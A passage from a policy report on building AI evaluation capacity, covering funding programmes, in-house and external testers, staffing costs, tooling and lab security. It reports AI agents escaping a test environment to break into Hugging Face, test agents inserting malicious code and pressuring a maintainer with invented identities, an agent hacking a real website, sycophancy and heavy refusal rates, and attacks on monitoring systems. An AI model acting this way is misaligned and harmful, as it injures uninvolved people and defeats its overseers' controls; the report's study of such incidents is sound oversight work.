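The team then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

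Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A test that only checked how well a model argues would miss these effects.

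In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did with their money as well as what they said they believed, though the sums were tiny.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger. A campaign would struggle to get most voters to do that, so the results are better evidence of what AI can do in a conversation than of how it would affect an election. AI companies have since released more capable models, which may perform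 differently.

Many of the researchers came from universities. Of the eight authors, three work for both Oxford and the AI Security Institute (AISI), including Hackenburg and AISI's research director, Summerfield. Two work only for AISI, and the other three are at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The methods also come largely from academic social science, where researchers have long used randomised experiments to measure changes in opinion. AISI continues to research persuasion, and had already published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. This kind of work suits academics particularly well because it can lead to a paper in a leading journal, and much of it needs no secret information.

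### What other governments chose

The United States relied more on membership of a research consortium than on grants. Its institute formed the consortium, in which universities, companies and civil society groups could work with federal staff. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an "evaluations ecosystem", with federal support for the science of measuring AI and meetings between government agencies and researchers at least twice a year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the British fund opened a week after the White House called for similar funding.

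A consortium costs a government much less than a grant programme and can include hundreds of organisations. But membership doesn't pay researchers' salaries, so it mostly suits groups that already have money. The American centre could not easily have copied the British approach from its own budget, since the Alignment Project alone is worth more than three times what the centre receives each year.

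Canada runs its academic programme through CIFAR, a research organisation that already funds scientists at many universities. Canada has also joined the British fund, the Alignment Project. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, invited CIFAR's readers to apply to it. Joining a foreign fund saves a smaller country the cost of running its own competition, but gives it less control over which projects are funded.

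Singapore based its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Academics there can do the institute's work as part of their ordinary jobs, without waiting for a call for proposals. The arrangement probably works less well for tests that need classified information, because universities are not set up to handle it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside researchers. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* said the remaining money would go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, so academics who want to choose their own questions may find a public fund more useful.

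### What makes it hard for academics to take part

One problem is that funding decisions can be slow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two timetables for the Challenge Fund. On the government's grants website, it allowed up to 12 weeks for a first decision and another 12 for the final one. On its own site, it promised a first decision in two to four weeks and a final one within four weeks of receiving the full application. On the slower timetable, an applicant could wait almost six months, not counting the time needed to write the full proposal, and companies may have released several new models by then.

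The two sites also gave different payment terms. One listed payment at the end of the project, and the other listed monthly payment after the work was done. Monthly payments are much easier for a small non-profit that has no savings to cover its salaries. The Alignment Project also pays monthly. AISI would also consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Short projects cause more trouble because they are hard to staff. AISI recommended four to six months for Alignment Project research that it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. It normally expected work to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. Several applicants asked how they could hire anyone in that time. AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetable and ask for a later start, and that it wouldn't reject a good proposal for this reason alone. A later start gives them time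 to recruit, but few researchers will move city for a six-month job. The funding also can't cover a four-year PhD, so a supervisor who uses it for a student has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

The agreement is also with the university, so the grant ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. AI companies and other universities often try to hire the same people, so this could cut short a project that was going well. AISI can offer academics some of the computing that might otherwise attract them to a company. Matching a company's salary is much harder for a public grant, and none of the three programmes was designed to do it.

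Funders can find it hard to review hundreds of applications, and shortcuts can go wrong. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the organisers of a different UKRI-funded call, for cybersecurity research, had used AI to reject half of the applications before any person read them. After a backlash, they agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). AISI said that it assessed every submission to the Alignment Project.

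Academics also cannot count on another funding round. AISI told unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project that they could revise their proposals and try again, and in February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August, the fund's website was still closed to applications, and AISI said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In October, AFP reported extra money for AISI that could pay for some of these grants, but the announcement AFP described did not set aside a share for universities.

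## What do evaluators inside AI companies contribute, and why would a government strengthen them?

A company's own evaluators start testing a model during training and continue while colleagues use it, whereas most academics can test it only after its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

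A model can do harm in that period too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that someone inside the company could misuse it, a thief could steal it, or it could take harmful actions on its own. For much of this time, only the company's own evaluators can find these problems early, which is probably the best reason for a government to care how good those evaluators are.

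### From training to release

During training, a company saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Evaluators can run quick automated tests on each one to track how an ability grows. Pass-or-fail tests show this growth poorly, because every checkpoint may fail until one suddenly passes. The AI Security Institute suggests giving partial marks for incomplete solutions, or splitting a hard task into steps, so that testers can see how close a model is to a worrying level of ability.

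OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company organises its evaluations. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with no live internet access. Employees then use the model for practical work before the company offers it to customers. Staff evaluate both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

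OpenAI tightened this process after July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now tests the environments as well as the models, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

Before release, evaluators check the model against the thresholds in the company's safety framework, its written policy on severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes two rounds of tests. The first measures what the model can do. For biological weapons, experts might identify the steps that stop most people from making one, such as practical laboratory work, and evaluators would test how much the model helps with them. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, and the second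 round checks whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

The company usually publishes a summary of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. System cards are useful, but the company decides what goes into them, and readers rarely get enough detail to repeat the tests.

The work continues after release. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most of the places where people use them. Its monitors check what a model does and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Cheating is easier to catch when a model writes down its intention to cheat, so OpenAI also evaluates how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment.

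Evaluators may also need to repeat earlier tests, because a model can gain abilities after release. The AI Security Institute gives the examples of a company adding web search or letting customers train the model further. Outsiders can also give a model new abilities by publishing better software for running agents, and the company may not notice for some time.

### What insiders have and what they lack

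An outside team that receives a model shortly before launch could spend much of its time learning what company evaluators already know about getting the model to perform well. Company evaluators can also search the training data to check whether the model has already seen a test's questions.

Company evaluators can also act on what they find by directly asking the people who train the model for changes before anyone outside the company has used it. An academic who discovers a weakness in a released model has to persuade the company to fix it.

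But their employer makes money by releasing models, and every extra week of testing costs it sales. Even honest evaluators may feel pressure to finish early or to describe an unclear result as reassuring. A company can reduce this problem by giving its evaluators a separate line of management or by setting up an internal audit team to check their work, although the auditors would still work for the same company.

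In-house teams also lack secret information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies may not have the data or expertise to test in classified areas.

Companies can pay for ordinary testing themselves, so a government can help in-house evaluators most by providing what the companies cannot easily buy, such as classified knowledge and criticism from people with no stake in a model's launch.

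### How AISI works with in-house teams

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for regular technical discussions before and during a test with the company staff who know the model best. These staff explain what the model can do, how they drew out its abilities and which safeguards they plan to add. They also share results from their tests, which AISI uses to calibrate its own tests.

Suppose a company's agent solves 60% of its hacking tasks, and AISI's version of the agent solves only 40% of similar ones. AISI's tasks may be harder, or its testers may have set the model up badly. The company's result gives the testers a reason to find out which before they report that the model is weak. If AISI scores higher instead, the company learns that it has underrated its model.

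But an outside team that adopts the company's prompts and settings may also copy its mistakes. AISI could avoid this by running some of its tests before looking at the company's results.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also help companies by telling them which attacks got past their safeguards, so that the companies can block those attacks. In September 2025 AISI described how it and CAISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. The companies gave the testers tools and safeguard details that they had not made public. In 2026 AISI's researchers also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI.

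This exchange has limits on both sides. AISI doesn't want to reveal its full testing method, since a company that knew every question could prepare its model for the test. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security. A company might therefore learn that its model has a dangerous ability without learning exactly how AISI found it.

AISI also tries to improve the methods that companies use when they test without it. When it published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, it committed to strengthening other people's ability to test safeguards as well as its own. It gives away software too, including Inspect. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook for anyone setting up evaluations, from a single researcher to an organisation starting from nothing. The largest companies probably need this least, because they already have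 engineers who can build such systems, but it could save a smaller developer a good deal of work.

Some ideas from the AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to have spread. In August 2024 AISI announced research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Six months later it published papers on how companies could use them to put their safety frameworks into practice. In November 2026 OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. AISI may deserve some of the credit, but other industries used safety cases long before AI companies, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI its own reasons to change.

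On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it thought frontier companies most urgently needed, and explained how it would develop them with industry and others. Because the approach is voluntary, companies can talk more openly about what isn't working, but they can also ignore a practice they find too expensive.

ExecutiveGov reported that three US federal agencies had issued voluntary advice on a narrower subject, with ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The agencies advise companies to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before resuming work, and notify the government. CAISI, under its new name, helped write the advice, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models securely. It had practical knowledge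 to share because it faces many of the same dangers as the companies' evaluators.

### What the companies want outsiders to do

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can confirm a company's tests, check its conclusions by other methods (which the Forum calls robustness), or supplement its staff.

| Function | What the outside assessor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Runs the company's tests again | Needs a nearly identical model and full records of the original test |
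| Confirmation by reviewing methods | Checks whether the tests measure what they are meant to | Misses mistakes made while running them |
| Confirmation by holistic review | Checks the argument that leads from the results to the release decision | Relies on documents, which may not match what happens in practice |
| Robustness through open-ended assessment | Chooses and runs its own tests | Quality varies, and suitable experts are scarce |
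| Robustness through adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | Depends heavily on the testers' skill |
| Supplementation | Builds specialist tests for the company's own use | Usually doesn't check the company's claims |

Replication is useful because assessors who follow a company's written procedure sometimes find errors in the original test, or discover that a small change in the prompt changes the result. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or just below a danger threshold. But an assessor who correctly repeats a badly designed test will get the same misleading answer. Assessors who review the method are more likely to catch the flaw, for instance by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles.

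Outside experts who supplement a company's own testing bring knowledge that the company lacks, but they become part of the in-house effort. A biologist who writes questions for a company's internal test improves that test, but her work isn't an independent opinion of the model, and the company shouldn't present it to the public as one.

The Forum is an industry body, and its report describes what member companies do or have considered, rather than a standard they must meet. It lets companies decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It also lets a company's own staff do an open-ended assessment if they know the subject well and are independent enough of the team that ran the first tests. That may be good internal practice, but it doesn't give people outside the company a second opinion.

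The report also suggests that a light check may be enough when a model is far from any danger threshold. But the company's own tests usually determine how far away the model is, so if those tests missed a dangerous ability, the model would get only the light check. A government body can avoid this by running at least a few tests of its own on every important model, including those the company considers harmless.

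All three functions help a company decide what to do with its model. A company has little reason to commission tests that would mainly help a government prepare hospitals or power companies for new kinds of attack.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their findings in August.

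The results were mixed for both companies. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model except o3, its own included, showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

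A competitor has technical skill that many outside testers lack, and it has no reason to hide the other company's problems. It might exaggerate them, but that is riskier when the two companies publish their results together, because the other company can reply. Each team also learned from the exercise how its tests worked on models the tests were not designed for.

It was still a limited check. The models were already public, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. Neither company had the other's early checkpoints or training data, and each knew much better how to get the best results from its own models than from the other's, so small differences in scores meant little. The tests mainly covered how models behave, often in artificial scenarios, rather than how much they could help someone build a weapon. Competing companies may also miss some of the same problems.

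### How far to trust a company's own tests

In-house evaluation can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model in September 2026 after finding that it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a successor to the company's flagship, so cancelling the launch was expensive. But politicians and reporters were watching OpenAI closely at the time, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so the case doesn't show that evaluators would be able to stop a similar release when the company was under less scrutiny.

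When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed people who work on evaluations in 2024, one interviewee at an AI developer said that pressure to release models quickly made it harder to push back and to take evaluations seriously. One interview isn't enough to establish how common the problem is, but the interviewee had little to gain by describing it.

Companies also do little to let others check their work. OpenAI scored 25% for third-party replication in a December 2025 assessment of company safety frameworks. The score measures written commitments, so OpenAI may do more in practice, but its policy doesn't require it to. The score doesn't measure whether OpenAI's tests are accurate, and without replication, outsiders have few ways to find out.

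A government can reasonably use in-house results as a warning. If a company reports that its own model is dangerous, the finding is probably true, because reporting it goes against the company's commercial interest. A finding that the model is safe needs more support, because the company benefits from it and the test may have missed something. Better in-house teams can therefore tell a government sooner where to look, but they can't replace the government's own tests of models that companies consider safe.

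### Three dismissals at OpenAI

This cooperation depends on employees feeling able to talk to outsiders. A dispute at OpenAI put that in doubt in October 2026. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide a model's chain of thought. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated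 the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

The outside researcher was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR had hired him as a contractor to help with its investigation. He denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny leaking any.

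OpenAI defended the dismissals in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the researchers had broken clear policies and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in their open letter about the dismissals. It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. It had told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

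The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal on chains of thought with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.

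Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI replied that the access itself was not the problem, but did not say what was.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was, and the Associated Press could not get a more specific explanation from the company for *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and an honest employee can still break a rule on confidential information.

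The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, whoever is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is only his account, but the fear would be reasonable, because staff have seen a colleague dismissed whose job included talking to METR, and they don't know which conversation was the mistake. The same fear could affect AISI. Its formal agreements with companies should protect routine meetings, but an evaluator who worries about saying too much may leave out informal remarks that would help AISI's testers decide where to look.

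In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping its plans to bring in outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wanted written rules for contact with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

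Anthropic had announced a rule of this kind shortly before. It told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories that the company considers likely to leak. According to Hindustan Times, one of those categories is the design of the models. An employee would at least know what not to discuss, but the exception would cover a new design that hid a model's reasoning, which is the change Balesni and Korbak feared most.

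## What people, money, tools and security does this require?

Governments find it harder to recruit skilled testers than to find the money to pay them. In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher. By the following May AISI had more than 30, and it now has over 100 technical staff. Its funding of £66 million a year is no more than £660,000 per technical employee, which presumably also has to cover policy staff, offices and some computing.

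METR has more money than it can easily spend on staff. In October 2024, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a group of donors. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had said in an interview that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Paying all 35 that much would cost $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments alone would cover four years of salaries.

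At METR's top rate, the American testing centre's whole budget of $10 million would pay for about 20 people.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems for independent checks on AI companies. They propose accrediting auditors, with endorsements for particular specialties, and suggest that organisations which lack a skill subcontract or form consortia. A consortium would let a small university group contribute its one virologist to an assessment without hiring the rest of a team, but it wouldn't increase the total number of virologists.

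### A year of testing in person-weeks

The number of people a testing body needs depends on how deeply it tests each model. The AI Security Institute has three tiers of testing: light (automated tests), standard (some manual work) and elevated (full red teaming). Its published timings range from a week or two to several weeks but don't include how many people each tier needs, so the following example uses invented numbers.

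Suppose companies release 24 models worth testing each year, and a testing body covers four risk areas. A standard test in one area takes three people two weeks. A quarter of these tests lead to a deeper study, which takes five people five weeks.

| | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | 24 × 4 = 96 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 576 |
| Deeper studies | 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 600 |
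| Both | | | 1,176 |

Each model takes 49 person-weeks on average. If each person works 44 weeks a year, that is slightly more than one person's working year, and the body needs about 27 people, not counting the work of writing new tests.

The figure for a standard test is plausible. In October 2026 METR described an exercise that also took six person-weeks and covered only one question about one company. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

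Deeper studies take just over half the time in the example, although only a quarter of the tests lead to one. The total therefore depends heavily on how often a result looks worrying. If half the tests led to a deeper study, the body would need about 40 people. More capable models will probably raise that share, since they are more likely to do something the testers haven't seen before.

Automated screening reduces staffing only modestly. Suppose a light test takes one person a week and clears half of the cases, while the same 24 go on to deeper study. The total falls to 984 person-weeks, or about 22 people. The body saves only four or five salaries, and it has to trust the light tests to do so.

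Companies don't space out their releases evenly, which makes the problem worse. If four of the 24 models arrive in the same fortnight, the standard tests alone will need 48 people at once (4 × 4 × 3). A body with 27 testers would have to skip some risk areas, shorten the tests or report after the models had gone on sale. Outside groups could help, but only if they already had the skills, the software and permission to use the models.

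### Models outgrow the tests

Testers also have to keep building new tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

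Newer models soon solved the test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. The test still separates older models from newer ones, but it cannot show which of the two Astra models is the better attacker.

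If a test like this takes four people half a year to build (another invented figure), replacing one test in each of the four risk areas every year takes eight more people, which raises the total from 27 to about 35. That is about the size of METR's entire workforce and roughly a third of AISI's technical staff, which leaves the rest of AISI's technical staff for research, software and security.

### Computing

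The cost of running a test depends partly on how long the testers let a model work. AI companies generally charge by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks, which puts poorer groups at a disadvantage.

Precision costs money too. If a model gets about half of *n* unrelated questions right, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly:

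1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Cutting it to five points takes 400 questions. That is affordable when each question needs one short answer, but much less so when each is a task that takes an agent hours. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

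The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme. That figure is the value of the whole facility, so we can't tell from it how much computing the testers use. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR takes no money from the major AI companies but gets free computing credits from them in exchange for helping to test their models. A university group without a supercomputer or free credits has to pay for computing out of its grant, and it may not know what a test will cost until it has run.

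### What Inspect does

Free software can lower these costs. Inspect, the toolkit that AISI released in spring 2024, handles the routine parts of a test.

The researcher first supplies a dataset of questions or tasks, usually with the right answers or marking instructions. A solver sets out how the model should tackle each one. It might send a single prompt, or give an agent tools and let it work for many steps. A scorer then marks the result by comparing it with the right answer, running a check or having another model apply a rubric. Inspect logs the messages, the tools the model used and the scores.

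Suppose a researcher has 200 questions about network security. After testing one model, she can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name. If a score looks odd, she can check the log to see whether the model gave wrong answers, refused to answer or ran into a software fault. The log also keeps the model's answers, so if she finds a mistake in her marking rules, she can re-mark the answers without paying for another run.

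She may not need to write the questions either. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, contains more than 200 ready-made tests in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. It told AISI that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure places to run agents. METR has built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. AISI chose these examples for its own announcement, so they don't show how many groups tried Inspect and gave up. But Apollo switched even though it already had a working framework, which is fairly strong evidence that Inspect is useful.

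If a similar framework takes two engineers six months to build, each group that adopts Inspect saves a person-year, nearly enough to test one more model in the staffing example. Inspect doesn't reduce the time experts spend deciding what a result means.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

A group also needs somewhere safe to run an agent and a way to keep its spending under control. AISI's Engineering Playbook explains how the institute handles these needs and links to the code where AISI has released it. It has five layers:

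- **Evaluate** covers the testing framework, including how to make tests repeatable and comparable across companies' models.
- **Isolate** covers how to run tests safely, with containment that matches the risk of the work.
- **Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they use, and lets an organisation audit that use and control its cost.
- **Run** provides the researcher's working platform, including the machine, the data and the computing.
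- **Scale** covers the supercomputer-sized systems needed to host the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

Groups can adopt one layer without the others. A doctoral student who asks a chatbot questions may need only the first, while a laboratory that lets agents write and run code also needs isolation. Very few universities will use the last layer, because they would need a supercomputer to apply its free guide.

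An incident at METR shows why it is useful to track spending with a system like Connect. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, a code that lets software use a company's model and charges the owner's account. METR (2026) says the attackers used up a substantial amount of credit, though it believes they saw no sensitive information. A university group could lose its computing budget for the year this way, and tracking its spending would at least help it notice the theft sooner.

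### The international network's guide

New evaluators also have to choose a suitable test and run it properly. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, published a guide for them called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide starts with the reason for the test. A ministry worried about online fraud, for example, would first define the ability it wants to measure, such as writing convincing messages in the style of a bank, and record what that definition leaves out. It would then look for existing tests that match. Some will be so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. Others will have too few questions to support a conclusion, or will have been online so long that models may have learned the answers.

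Evaluators comparing two models should always mark both in the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. To find out the most that each model can do, they should tune the prompts for each and record every change and its effect. If they want to know which model works better with a particular prompt, they should give both models that prompt unchanged.

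The network, like AISI, wants people to check a sample of the automatic marking. It does not say whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. That is awkward for the groups the guide is meant to help, since the guide says they will often be short of resources.

The network's guide covers only automated tests that others have already built. It doesn't cover agent tests, attacks on safeguards, expert red teaming or uplift studies, and it doesn't explain how to interpret the results. So it can help a newcomer with the light tier, but most of the person-weeks in the staffing example go on work it doesn't cover. AISI says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

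France's testing body has published separate advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing or experts. As AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it, they should first establish who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision, and then start with light tests. This is good advice for any evaluator, but it could keep a small group from spending its whole grant on a precise answer that isn't needed.

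### AISI's agents act against real people

Testing bodies need secure facilities as much as they need people and computers, because an accident may force them to stop work. This happened to AISI in the summer of 2026.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI then discovered that some of the agents had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the task's 122 runs, which covered seven models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it.

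AISI contained the incident within an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 harmful actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). None of the most serious attempts succeeded, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and had switched off the filters that normally limit a model's help with cyberattacks. The agents had not escaped, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the incident.

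AISI had been studying how well its sandboxes worked, which was a sensible precaution but addressed a different problem. In March it published a test of whether agents can break out of them. In April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

Mistakes in some of AISI's test prompts also played a part by making the task harder, which pushed the model towards more extreme ways of solving it. Such mistakes can make any test's score misleading, but when an agent can reach the internet, they can also affect people with no connection to the test.

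Other testers had similar trouble that summer. At Irregular, a setup mistake gave models internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. In August, METR did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone.

### The pause and the repairs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Several of its teams worked on the repairs, with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation activity.

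AISI says it has made the three changes it promised to make before restarting the riskiest tests. It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors evaluations while they run. It has also reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments in which agents work. AISI called this the first phase and said it has more to do.

The repairs took about two months and left those teams with less time for testing. In the staffing example, stopping all work in one risk area for two months would leave about 49 person-weeks of tests undone, as much as it takes to test one model in all four areas. AISI probably lost less, because it paused only its riskiest cyber tests. But the pause came just as OpenAI was warning that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

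A testing body should expect to lose some time this way and plan its staffing accordingly. The alternative is worse, because a government body whose agents injure the public during a test might not be allowed to continue.

### What the same standard would cost a university

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and rebuilt many of its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the work had caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it covers.

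A university could probably afford the extra computing, which would come to £10,000 on a budget of £50,000. Staff would cost much more, because matching OpenAI's response times means having somebody available whenever an agent is running. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and its staff must then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

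Keeping one person on watch at all times takes five people, because 52 weeks contain 8,736 hours and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them. If each person costs £80,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is £400,000 a year, twice the largest grant from AISI's Challenge Fund.

The group could run its agents only when someone is at work. A 200-hour test would then take five weeks instead of just over eight days, and the model might be on sale before the test finished. AI may eventually make the job cheaper. AISI has already used frontier models to search its research platform for setup errors, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

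OpenAI's monitors examine signals inside the model as it produces each token, which requires access that a university can't buy. Academics who use a model through a company's ordinary service can see only what goes in and what comes out, so they would have to rely on the agent's visible actions.

A university that tests unreleased models or stores dangerous test questions would also have to protect them from theft. Two months after the theft of its key, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. It had the funding to do so quickly, but a professor on a fixed grant would have to take the money from the research.

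Time is another problem. A two-month pause would use up a third of a six-month grant, and the researchers would still need their salaries.

Most academic testing doesn't need this level of protection. Studying persuasion or asking a model medical questions doesn't give it a way to attack anyone's computer. The strict standard matters for agents that have strong hacking skills, few safeguards and a way to reach the outside world. A university could test such agents without internet access, but it would then learn less about what they would do with it.

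For the remaining tests, sharing a facility makes more sense than building one in every university. A government body could let academics run their tests on its secure systems, where its staff would supervise the agents. If ten groups shared five supervisors, each group would pay for half a position. But the groups would depend on their host for permission and computing time, and all ten might have to stop if the host had another accident.

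## What access and legal protection do outside evaluators need?

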